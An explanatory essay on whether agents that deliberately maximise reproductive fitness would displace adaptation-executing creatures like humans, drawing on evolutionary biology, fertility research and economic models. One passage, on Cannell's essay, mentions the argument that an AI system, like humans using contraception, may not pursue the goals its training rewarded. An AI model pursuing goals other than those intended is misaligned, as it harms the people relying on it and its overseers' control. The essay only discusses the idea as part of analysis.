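# Would agents that aim directly at reproductive success displace creatures, like humans, that do not?

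## What is the difference between maximising fitness and carrying out evolved habits?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. It produced human beings, yet few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. They want food, sex, company, respect and the welfare of the people they love, and in the past these desires led to children often enough to persist. Several writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, have argued that if selection continues, agents that pursue reproductive success on purpose should eventually displace creatures that do not. Judging this argument requires some evolutionary biology, above all the distinction between what selection favours and what evolved creatures want.

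### Selection, mutation and fitness

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance). Different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Darwin used wolves as one example. Long-legged wolves run faster, so they catch more prey and starve less often. Their cubs tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over the generations.

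Philosophers have found exceptions to the three conditions. For example, a variant that leaves no more offspring than its rivals can still spread if it breeds in half the time. The conditions must also hold for the same parents. Having many offspring does not help a trait spread unless the parents who have them are also the ones whose offspring resemble them.

An argument about selection can apply beyond animals because its logic does not depend on genes or flesh. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, one of the founding texts of evolutionary psychology, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) remark that the same logic would apply to self-reproducing robots, or to anything else that reproduces and can pass on changes.

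New variants come from mutation, which in biology means an accidental change in the design that a parent passes on. Most mutations do damage, and a small proportion help. In the argument about displacement, the word has to cover any change in an inherited trait between parent and offspring, so children who do not keep their parents' values also count as mutants.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is due to inherited differences. Genes give people two eyes, yet the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero, because most people with only one lost the other to accident or disease. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, notes that steady selection for a trait usually drives its heritability towards zero, since nearly everybody ends up with the favoured version. A trait with low heritability may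 therefore still be a product of selection, though selection has little inherited variation left to act on.

Fitness is the expected long-run contribution of a type to later generations, compared with its rivals. The definition says "expected" because luck doesn't change fitness. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, the twins were still equally fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* likens fitness to fragility, which a glass can have without ever breaking. The definition says "long-run" because having the most offspring can lead to fewer descendants. A bird that hatches too many chicks may have to divide the food so thinly that all of them die, while a neighbour with a smaller brood raises every one.

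A type that reproduces well can still be displaced by a rival that reproduces slightly better. Suppose two asexual types begin in equal numbers, and members of the first leave an average of 1.1 surviving offspring each, while members of the second leave 1.0. The first type has a selective advantage of 10%, meaning that its numbers relative to the second's rise by 10% each generation. It makes up about 72% of the population after ten generations and more than 99% after fifty. If both types left twice as many offspring, 2.2 and 2.0, the second type's numbers would grow enormously, but its share of the population would shrink exactly as before. If land or food then ran short, its numbers would fall too.

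### Counting relatives

An organism can pass on its genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of them, as well as by having children. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced a measure called inclusive fitness, which weights effects on relatives by their relatedness. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* explains that relatedness runs from 1 for identical twins to 0 for a random member of the population. It is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins. Selection can favour helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and c is the number the helper loses.

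Suppose a bird could rear four chicks if she tended only her own nest. If she spends some of her time helping her sister, she rears three, and her sister rears three more than she would have alone. The helper loses one chick but gains ½ × 3 = 1.5 when her sister's extra chicks are weighted by relatedness, so her inclusive fitness rises from 4 to 4.5. Giving the same help to a cousin would add only ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, so her inclusive fitness would fall to 3.375. Only the three extra chicks count, not the sister's whole brood. Hamilton's own definition, which *The inclusive fitness controversy* reproduces, also excludes any of the bird's own chicks that she owes to help from others; otherwise two birds could both count the same chick.

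### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is an inherited feature, such as the eye or a mother's milk, that selection built up because it solved some problem bearing on reproduction. According to Tooby and Cosmides, individual organisms are "best thought of" as executors of such adaptations and not as maximisers of fitness. They reason that selection can only sort designs over many generations and cannot adjust one animal's conduct to its particular situation. The animal inherits the resulting mechanisms, which produce its behaviour in response to its present surroundings. That behaviour will tend to serve fitness where the present resembles the past, but there is no reason to expect this where the two differ.

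Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, illustrates the difference with the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and critical sources of calories, and people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries today calories are plentiful enough to do harm, but the taste has not changed. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food the taste evolved to deal with. Yudkowsky writes that nobody with the deliberate goal of spreading their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That overstates the case a little, since sharing a cookie may help a courtship, but people clearly do not decide whether to eat cookies by calculating how it will affect their reproduction.

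Symons's harsher example is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis, which seriously harmed their health. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home, for a twelve-hour supply. The men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men had more trouble obtaining wives. The smokers were responding to drugs that were absent when their brain chemistry evolved.

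### Four kinds of creature

"Does not maximise fitness" can mean several things, and the argument about displacement depends on distinguishing them. According to Tooby and Cosmides, evolved minds hold modest goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but not the grand goals of having as many offspring as possible or maximising one's fitness. Even these two grand goals can differ, since the chicks that starved show that having as many offspring as possible does not always maximise fitness.

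Four people who each inherit a fortune might use it differently. The first is an adaptation-executor, who acts on evolved drives. She buys a house with a view, eats well, impresses her friends and has two children because she loves children. The second wants many children for their own sake. He has as many as the money will feed, and may leave them too poor to raise families of their own. The third is a direct fitness maximiser, whose explicit goal is her own long-run reproductive success and who chooses whatever serves it. She might have five children, pay for her sister's next three and invest the rest for her great-grandchildren, or have no children for ten years while the capital grows. The fourth is an instrumental maximiser, who has some other final goal, such as the survival of his religion, and wants descendants and wealth as a means to it. For a long time he may be impossible to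 tell from the third, because their choices differ only when serving the religion would leave him with fewer descendants.

Real people both maximise fitness and carry out evolved habits, and the difference is one of degree because a drive can aim at something close to fitness or far from it. A wish for babies is closer to fitness than a wish for sex, and a wish for grandchildren is closer still. Either people who love large families or people who calculate how to leave the most descendants could displace everyone else by outbreeding them, but the resulting futures would be quite different.

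Tooby and Cosmides go further and suspect that no computational system could have fitness as its goal. If that is strictly true, agents that aim directly at fitness do not exist and cannot displace anyone. But a person can adopt the aim of having many descendants and look for ways to achieve it. The doubt is more convincing as a claim that it is hard to work out which action serves that aim best, and that difficulty is part of why evolution produced drives instead.

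### Two levels of explanation

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the distinction confuses how organisms work with why they work that way. The commenter argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, tried to reach good positions by executing instructions, and that organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by carrying out adaptations. On this view, a creature fails in strange surroundings only because they do not match its built-in expectations. Much writing about biology uses similar language. Tim Tyler, in *God's Utility Function*, treats evolution as a process that acts to maximise some quantity, and *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* describes as "incredibly useful" the approximation that organisms look *as if* designed to maximise their fitness.

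The objector went too far in adding that nobody had ever believed organisms maximise their actual fitness, and that Tooby and Cosmides were therefore attacking a straw man. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) quotes working biologists who came close to this view. Robin Dunbar suggested that varied social behaviour might express a single deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Austin Hughes insisted that if biologists explain a widespread present behaviour at all, they must explain it by its current contribution to inclusive fitness.

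The two explanations are compatible. Selection explains why people have a sweet tooth, and the sweet tooth explains why they eat the cake. Both lead to the same predictions in the environment where the drive evolved, but to different ones in a new environment. LessWrong's *adaptation executors* observes that if taste tracked fitness, people on a modern diet, rich in calories and short of vitamins and minerals, would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Their tastes mostly have not changed in this way.

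Israeli kibbutzim supply a less familiar test. In some of these communes unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides put this down to an old mechanism against incest, which takes long closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship. Among foragers the sign was reliable. In the kibbutz it ruled out perfectly suitable partners. Someone who assumes that people maximise fitness has to go looking for a hidden advantage in the avoidance, and with enough ingenuity will always find one. The mechanism predicts the avoidance whether it pays or not. (Low birth rates in rich countries are the usual example on a larger scale, though how much they prove is a matter of dispute.)

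If the rules of chess changed overnight, Deep Blue would go on playing the old game very well, because it maximised a score its programmers had built in, and that score would now be the wrong one. So calling something a "maximiser" means little unless we say what it maximises. A human being might be excellent at maximising comfort or esteem while doing badly at fitness. The question of displacement depends on whether a creature changes its behaviour when its drives no longer promote its reproductive success. A direct fitness maximiser would do so as soon as it noticed, whereas an adaptation-executor has to wait for selection to change its descendants.

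### Does selection itself maximise fitness?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four versions of the claim that selection, rather than the organism, maximises fitness, and finds problems with all of them. Two concern the average fitness of a population: that evolution settles exactly where the average is at a maximum, or that selection at least always pushes the average upwards. The other two concern individuals: that evolution settles only where every organism has the best of the feasible designs, or that selection always pushes towards such a state.

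The claims about averages fail in simple models. Sex breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes. Competition can also lower average fitness. Trees that grow taller than their neighbours get more light, but once all of them are tall, they have put a lot of resources into wood and get only as much light as before. On the modern reading, R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 is true of only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. The theorem equates the rate of this change with the additive genetic variance in fitness. Because that variance can never be negative, the theorem seemed to imply that average fitness would rise steadily, but selection itself often alters the genes' average effects.

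Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem for claims that natural selection optimises individuals. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause the anaemia. Where malaria is common, selection therefore keeps the gene in the population, and some children in every generation inherit two copies, which leaves them far from the best available design.

Birch concludes that maximisation holds only for particular traits, where the environment stayed the same for long enough and the genes were flexible enough for selection to overcome the obstacles to it. Selection alone therefore does not show that the future will be full of perfect maximisers. The argument for displacement requires only that one type outgrow another generation after generation and that offspring resemble their parents.

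The question is whether agents that aim at their own long-run reproductive success would grow faster than creatures that act on older drives, until those creatures died out or dwindled to a trivial share of population and resources. If so, could creatures with other goals keep pace, or bring selection under control before that happened?

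## Are people really not fitness maximisers?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that people who wanted to maximise their offspring would probably do best to donate sperm or eggs as often as possible. For a healthy young man, each sperm donation takes little time, other people pay to raise the children, and in some countries the clinic pays him. Yet most people don't donate, and Bostrom's explanation is that they have no "great desire for reproductive success abstractly conceived".

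Sperm and egg donation are imperfect examples. Clinics turn applicants away, many limit how many families may use one donor, and they could not find enough recipients if every man volunteered. Egg donation also involves hormone injections and a minor operation. But fitness maximisers would compete fiercely for the limited places. Men would pay clinics to accept them, lie about their medical histories and donate under several names, and hardly anyone does these things. Some men may refuse to donate because they dislike the thought of having children they will never meet. If so, they care about knowing and raising their children, which is different from caring how many they have.

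Family size is more ordinary evidence that people don't maximise fitness. Bostrom adds that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, and that welfare programmes would keep alive any children they couldn't support. The UN's projections put world fertility in 2026 at 2.23 children per woman. In a paper reported in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted that figure for recent birth registrations and got 2.19 at most. They estimate that the world needs about 2.20 to keep its population steady in the long run, so fertility may have just dropped below replacement, though they accept that such a small gap could be measurement error. Low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia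 and 0.87 in Thailand. About 68% of the world's people live in countries below 2.1, according to the UN figures in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026).

Low birth rates alone do not show that people are indifferent to having descendants. Some people want children but never find a partner, or start too late. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that childlessness in Japan rose from 14.3% of men born in 1943–47 to 39.9% of men born in 1971–75, and from 11.6% to 27.6% of women in the same cohorts. It is unlikely that all of them chose it. A more serious difficulty with inferring indifference from low birth rates is that a fitness maximiser might have a small family on purpose.

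### Could small families leave more descendants?

The idea comes from the ornithologist David Lack, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that selection sets the number of eggs in a nest at the largest brood the parents can feed. He tested this by moving hatchlings between nests. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews the experiments that followed. In some, the untouched nests did best, as Lack predicted. In others, enlarged broods produced more survivors, but this did not always mean more over the parents' lifetimes. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but died sooner, and so raised fewer in total.

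The economist Gary Becker described a similar trade-off for human parents, who can use their money to have more children or to spend more on each child. Several evolutionary theorists then suggested that modern parents have few children because well-educated, prosperous children will eventually produce more descendants. This explanation requires a large gain per child. A couple who have two children instead of four will have more grandchildren only if each of the two has more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had.

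Having many children was risky for parents before modern medicine. Penn and Smith (2006), in *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, examined 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895, and found that parents who had more children, or had them faster, tended to die earlier, especially mothers. But this does not show that having fewer children was the better reproductive strategy. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study of a population with high birth and death rates in which the couples with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children. In all the others, couples who had more births had more surviving children, though the gain from each extra birth sometimes shrank.

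Comparisons of large and small families can mislead in both directions. Richer parents can afford both more children and better care, which hides the harm to children of having many siblings. Parents who lose a child may have another to replace it, which makes large families look more dangerous for children than they are.

Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested the theory on a modern population in 1995, using interviews with more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If small families were the better strategy, men who grew up in them should have had more children themselves. These men had more schooling and higher incomes, but no more children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, object that earlier samples like this one were opportunistic and stopped at a single generation of offspring. Such samples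 would miss a benefit that took three generations to appear.

Their own study could have detected one. It followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using national registers to trace all their recorded descendants to the end of 2009. By then nearly all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, along with the first of their great-grandchildren. To estimate each person's fitness, Goodman and colleagues worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect at their age, and weighted that number by relatedness, so that a child counted for a half, a grandchild for a quarter and so on.

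The economic part of the theory held up well. Cohort members from families with seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families with one or two. Their incomes were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and they were much less likely to enter university. These figures are adjusted for the parents' social position. Small families helped most when the parents already had high status, and some of the advantage lasted for two more generations.

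The reproductive part did not. Beyond the first generation, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive childhood or to marry, and they had no more children. The researchers also looked for the family size that left the most descendants. Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children over the whole range. If restraint increased fitness, the line would have levelled off at some moderate number of children and then fallen. Cohort members had 1.7 children each on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness. Across the cohort, number of children correlated with estimated fitness at 0.84. Part of that correlation is automatic, because childless people have no descendants, but that does not make the relationship linear among people who had many children.

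They found that high-status families had about as many grandchildren as low-status families but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009, because they had their first children later (at 27.2 years on average in the original cohort, against 25.8). Breeding sooner normally helps a type spread, but it can do the opposite in a shrinking population. If every generation is 0.9 times the size of the last, a lineage that fits four generations into a century falls to 66% of its original size, while one that fits in three falls only to 73%.

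Goodman and colleagues could not assign family sizes at random, and parents of many children may have been healthier or better off in ways not recorded in the registers. Sweden's welfare state also reduces the cost of raising a large family. And because the country stayed out of both world wars, the data cannot rule out that inherited wealth saves a lineage in some rare catastrophe. The view that small families maximise fitness now depends on possibilities like these, because having fewer, better-placed children did not lead to more grandchildren. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that modern families are much smaller than any model of fitness maximisation would predict.

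### Do people turn money into children?

If people used their resources to leave descendants, the rich should have larger families than the poor. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining called the failure of this prediction the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. He reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining noted that sociobiologists most often cited those cohorts as evidence for their views.

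Better records have since complicated this. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up everything that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 had earned or received from age 20 to 60. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income, many of them homemakers, had the most children. In later cohorts such women had the fewest, and above a certain income it made little difference how much a woman earned. State payments to mothers account for part of the change. Kolk reports in his summary, *Income and fertility*, that if one counts only pay from work, the relationship between women's income and number of children turns positive only among those born in the 1970s.

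Ability does not follow Vining's rule everywhere either. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) compared conscripts' intelligence test scores with the number of children they later had, and found that men with higher scores had more children. A working paper, *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, compares brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. But *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports that researchers in Iceland found a negative relationship. Vining described some countries in one period, and his pattern does not hold in all modern societies.

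The Swedish findings still do little to support the view that people maximise fitness. Richer people can have more children than poorer people even when almost everyone has far fewer than they could raise. In Kolk's data, people with two to four children had the highest lifetime incomes, but a wealthy Swede could provide for many more than four. Much of the difference between rich and poor also comes from childlessness among people with low incomes, who may have trouble finding partners, so it reflects poor people's circumstances at least as much as rich people's desire for children.

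Wealthy men in other times did use their power to have very large numbers of children. A chapter of the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) lists royal harems of 4,000 to 16,000 women in India, China and Aztec Mexico, and describes rules of access that raised the women's fertility. That is closer to deliberate maximisation than anything in the Swedish registers, though a desire for sex and domination would explain most of it. The same chapter gives tentative evidence that some people limited their reproduction long before modern contraception. Some herders seem to have married fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child would inherit more livestock. The chapter tentatively suggests that people first stopped maximising their descendants when they had property to leave them.

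Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain why property might have had this effect. Among foragers, wealth was largely food, and well-fed women conceived sooner, so prosperity led to more births without anyone planning it. Money has no such effect on the body. People kept the inclination to invest in skills and in their children's prospects, which had paid off in the past, and modern labour markets reward that investment almost without limit. Kaplan and colleagues also think that many educated people have fewer children than they wanted because they spend years training and looking for a partner. On this account, fertility is low partly because people want fewer children and partly because they don't have as many as they want. Neither looks like how someone would behave if their overriding aim were to leave descendants, since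 such a person would notice the delay and try to shorten it.

### Are there any exceptions?

Even if most people do not maximise fitness, a few might. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had written that humans are not literally optimising for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. Tekofsky (2022), in *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, replied that this was untrue of some people, who approach every major decision by asking how to have the most and the best children. They choose partners for health and parental qualities, and give up careers that would not leave room for a family.

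The two also disagreed about a thought experiment. Soares imagined someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your fitness better. He would refuse. Tekofsky thought that people are put off by the brain surgery, and that they would happily take a pill that made healthy food delicious. She also imagined a perfect partner who would die if exposed to fine art, and guessed that most single people would give up the art. One commenter said he would take the pill, but to lose weight and live more comfortably; it had not occurred to him that it might let him have more children. Choices like these are weak evidence about whether fitness is a motive, because almost everybody wants good health and a loving partner anyway.

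Soares's harsher version separates the motives better. In it, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that would do everything possible to spread your genes. A strict fitness maximiser would gladly accept. Tekofsky said she would turn it down, and admitted that this made her a mediocre maximiser at best.

She later withdrew the essay's main claim and marked the essay "Deprecated" after commenters changed her mind. She had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies all week but keeps one evening free for a partner is still optimising for grades. In the strict sense, an optimiser always takes the option that most increases one quantity, regardless of its effect on anything else.

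She was persuaded partly by a discussion of the people who look like the best candidates for real maximisers, fertility doctors who had secretly used their own sperm to treat patients. A commenter pointed out that none of those he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring, such as by bribing colleagues to use their sperm or paying for a dozen surrogate mothers, which they could have afforded. They took an opportunity their jobs gave them and otherwise lived like other doctors.

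Tekofsky also said that during her first pregnancy she began to feel like part of an organism that spans generations, with her own survival secondary to that of the bloodline. A commenter replied that a fitness maximiser would have cared about her relatives in the same way before she became pregnant, and would have valued each cousin about an eighth as much as herself. Devotion that begins with pregnancy looks much more like a mother's love, which may well serve fitness even though she was not calculating fitness when she felt it.

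The disagreement was mostly about what "fitness maximiser" means. Nobody denied that some people organise their lives around having children. In the terms used here, most of them are adaptation-executors with an unusually strong wish for a family, and a few may be instrumental maximisers who want descendants for the sake of a faith or a family name. Whether anyone is a strict, direct fitness maximiser is an empirical question, and the discussion produced no convincing example. Tekofsky's other prediction was that people who put children first will soon be the majority. That depends on how many children they have and whether those children take after them, not on whether they are maximisers in the strict sense.

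### Success by which measure?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the idea that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. He was answering writers who cite contraception as a warning that an AI system may not pursue the goals its training rewarded. He argues that humans, measured by the number of copies of their genes, have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence tended to make creatures lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by clever species that died out, and nobody has found any. He considers human reproductive success an excellent result, and thinks it is a mistake to complain that people achieved it through hunger and lust rather than by aiming at it directly.

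None of this contradicts Soares on the facts. There are about eight billion people, and they use contraception. The two accounts measure success differently. Suppose one couple raises two children while the average couple around them raises three. The species grows by half in a generation, so it is doing well if we measure total population. The number of copies of the couple's genes stays the same, since each child carries half of each parent's. But the couple is losing if we measure their genes' share of the population, which falls by a third.

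A critic in the comments argued that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population. In the critic's example, carriers of a gene reproduce slightly more than everybody else, but each copy of the gene makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Because carriers always do better than the non-carriers around them, the gene spreads until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the reverse effects, which harms its carriers but helps the species, disappears.

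Others found it perverse to call the first gene successful, because by that measure a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, and spread to all ten, would be completely successful. They added that selection between groups and between species works against such genes. It probably does, but the critic replied that most selection takes place within species, where genes compete for shares of the population.

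Displacement, too, depends on each type's share of the total population, so we can't judge it by the number of humans. Cannell himself accepts that it could happen, saying that if people's other drives began to fail too often, genes for consciously pursuing descendants would become more common.

One commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that humans would then come second to cattle. Farmers breed cattle for food, and cattle do not aim to be numerous. A type can evidently do very well by headcount or weight without its members representing fitness as a goal, so high numbers are no evidence that they do. Cannell agrees that people mostly don't. He writes that evolution did not make humans consciously optimise for fitness because that alone would probably have been a "stupid failure of a design". We cannot judge from the size of the human population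 whether he is right, because there has never been a population of direct fitness maximisers to compare it with.

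## Why did natural selection not build direct maximisers?

As far as anyone knows, natural selection has never produced an animal that wanted only descendants, despite having had hundreds of millions of years to do so. Such an animal might look like an obvious improvement on the ones that evolved. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes how these creatures would live. They would eat because they had worked out that starving creatures have no offspring, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets did more harm than good. They would have no interest in sex with contraception. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became so ill that she used up more than she contributed, and would then kill herself.

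Natural selection may have failed to build direct maximisers for any of three reasons. Animals may have been unable to learn which acts would leave more descendants. Working this out for every decision may have taken too much time and brainpower. Or there may have been no evolutionary path from existing brains to those of direct maximisers. Direct maximisers would do badly even now if these obstacles remain for people who understand evolution. But if the obstacles held back only animals that knew nothing of evolution, the absence of direct maximisers so far is weak evidence about the future.

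### The results come too late

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, imagine an animal with a single rule, which is to do whatever will give it more grandchildren by the end of its life. It has to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. If it eats fruit and ends up with nine grandchildren, it still doesn't know whether faeces would have given it twelve. It could watch what happens to others, but they differ in many ways besides their diet, and it would have to wait two generations for the result. An animal that finds the smell of faeces disgusting avoids the whole problem. (Nothing smells bad in itself, as dung flies show.)

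The effects of incest are even harder to learn from experience. A woman who sleeps with her brother and later loses a baby cannot tell which of the many things she did that year was the cause. Even if she worked it out, she might start avoiding her relatives altogether and lose the benefits of helping them.

A person who aimed directly at reproductive success could not learn from experience how much to help her relatives. By Hamilton's rule, she should give up one child of her own for her full brother's sake only if he gains more than two. She could not work this out from anything she observed, and *Origins of Domain Specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) points out that her family would give her bad advice. Her mother's inclusive fitness rises whenever the brother gains more than one child, and the brother's own rises whenever he gains more than half a child, so both have reason to press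 her to be too generous. Natural selection can find the right balance because it acts on the results of millions of lives over thousands of generations.

Even a simple choice is hard to learn from one's own offspring, because there are so few of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, while option B produces two with probability ⅓ and one with probability ⅔. A learner tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tied. It will commit to B, the worse option, a third of the time. After committing, the learner can expect 1.56 offspring on average, while a rival born with a preference for A can expect 1.67. That gives the rival a selective advantage of about 7%, enough to double its numbers relative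 to the learner's in ten generations.

People who understand evolution are much better placed, because they can learn from strangers' lives. Readers of the Swedish study of family size, for example, know that people with more children left more descendants, without waiting for great-grandchildren of their own. Cosmides and Tooby themselves allow that evolutionary biologists can assess an act's effects on fitness after several generations. But the people in the Swedish study were born about a century ago, and a couple planning a family today must guess whether the same strategy still works.

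### Could any creature have fitness as its goal?

These examples also lead Tooby and Cosmides to suspect that no computational system could have fitness as its goal. They compare "maximise your inclusive fitness" to the commandment to love your neighbour as yourself. The commandment doesn't settle who should pay when your neighbour's ox falls into your pit, which they suggest is why Jewish scholars needed the Talmud to apply the law to particular cases. The instruction to maximise fitness is just as unhelpful for deciding what to do about a tiger or a needy cousin.

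Yudkowsky replies that a pure reproductive reasoner is possible in principle if it is born with the necessary knowledge as well as the goal. He says it would eat without feeling hunger, as long as it knew that starving would stop it reproducing. This is his answer to people who object that such a creature would starve. He says it would also explore without a separate drive of curiosity, if it knew that ancestors who explored without any particular purpose had left more descendants.

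Yudkowsky is right about the literal claim. People can have a goal even when its results come late. For example, people aim to live to ninety by reading about what killed others, although they can't find out which of their own habits worked until it is too late to change them.

Cosmides and Tooby were mainly arguing against the idea that the mind consists only of general-purpose learning, and a direct fitness maximiser need not have such a mind. She could be born with a fear of snakes and a capacity for grammar, and still choose a husband by asking who would help her leave the most descendants. Tooby and Cosmides add that even conscious planning depends on categories that past selection shaped. Relying on these categories could lead her to plan badly in unfamiliar surroundings, but everyone who plans has the same problem.

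### Calculation is expensive

A creature that knew everything relevant would still have to work out what to do. Cosmides and Tooby ask what a purely general reasoner would do as a tiger bounded towards it. It might consider filing its toenails, turning a cartwheel or singing a song, and would have to estimate how many grandchildren each would bring. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, there are a million plans to compare. Fear limits the options to running, fighting and hiding, and it allows for false alarms because they are less harmful than being eaten.

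Specialised responses can be better as well as quicker. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They climb a tree at the leopard call, look up or dive into the bushes at the eagle call, and stand up and search the grass at the snake call. With only one general alarm, they would not know which to do. More brainpower might help, but it has serious drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, note that humans already spend an unusual amount of energy on their brains, have a long childhood, and run a higher risk of dying in childbirth because babies' heads are so large.

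Calculating how an action will affect reproductive success takes time and effort, even for someone who understands evolution well. A direct maximiser could recognise this and rely on her reflexes when a tiger approaches. She would save deliberation for important decisions that allow time for it, such as whom to marry, when to start a family and whether to emigrate. Chess players who want to win do much the same when they play the opening from memory. The time and effort of calculation are a good reason to expect any successful maximiser to rely heavily on habits, but they are not a reason for her to have some other goal.

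### Selection had to start from older brains

Yudkowsky's main explanation is that animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A squirrel-like ancestor could not have foreseen that the food it ate in autumn would become fat and keep it alive until spring, when it would mate and have young. It didn't need to, because the food tasted good immediately. When human ancestors later began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That was a fairly small change, whereas replacing all the rewards with one goal and a body of facts would have meant rebuilding the whole system.

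An engineer might build a direct maximiser, but selection has no foresight, and it tends to eliminate intermediate designs that reproduce less well than their rivals. A mutant with less hunger and no inborn knowledge that food matters would starve. Tooby and Cosmides explain that a large jump in design is very unlikely because a complex adaptation requires many genes, which sexual reproduction reshuffles in every generation. The full set would almost never come together in one individual unless most of the genes were already common.

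Samuelson and Swinkels argue similarly that a mutation can readily strengthen or weaken sexual desire. Mutations could far less easily produce an inborn belief that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and that the odds depend on the partner's age and health. They reckon that a couple of dozen pages could hold a fairly complete description of basic grammar, which people do seem to be partly born with. But a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and would probably still be a worse guide to eating than our tastes are.

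Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive fitness. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries and inclusive fitness for only a few decades. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent who set out to maximise inclusive fitness without knowing modern biology would "fall flat on its face".

Of the three explanations, the historical one weakens most once people understand evolution. A person can now learn about reproductive success from a book in an afternoon, adopt it as a goal and teach it to her children, without any change in her genes. Yudkowsky guesses that a billion more years of selection might turn our descendants into true fitness maximisers, but he is referring to genetic changes to the brain. The older drives remain, however. A man who resolves to have ten children will still want sleep, money and quiet, and those desires will compete with his resolution every day.

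### How good does the information have to be?

Economic models of this problem show more exactly when drives do better than a direct aim at offspring. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asked why individuals have utility functions, or scales of values for ranking outcomes, when selection might have produced fixed responses instead. He used a "bandit problem", in which someone chooses repeatedly among slot machines without knowing their odds, and showed that an individual with suitable inborn values and a simple rule of thumb can adapt rapidly to odds that no ancestor ever met.

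Robson and Robalino give a foraging example. If the best berries had always grown on the same hill, selection could have produced an automaton that went there. But the places where berries grow change, so people do better if they are born liking various foods and learn for themselves where each one grows. They compare selection to the owner of a firm, who knows less than the manager about the daily business and so offers the manager a share of the profits instead of detailed orders.

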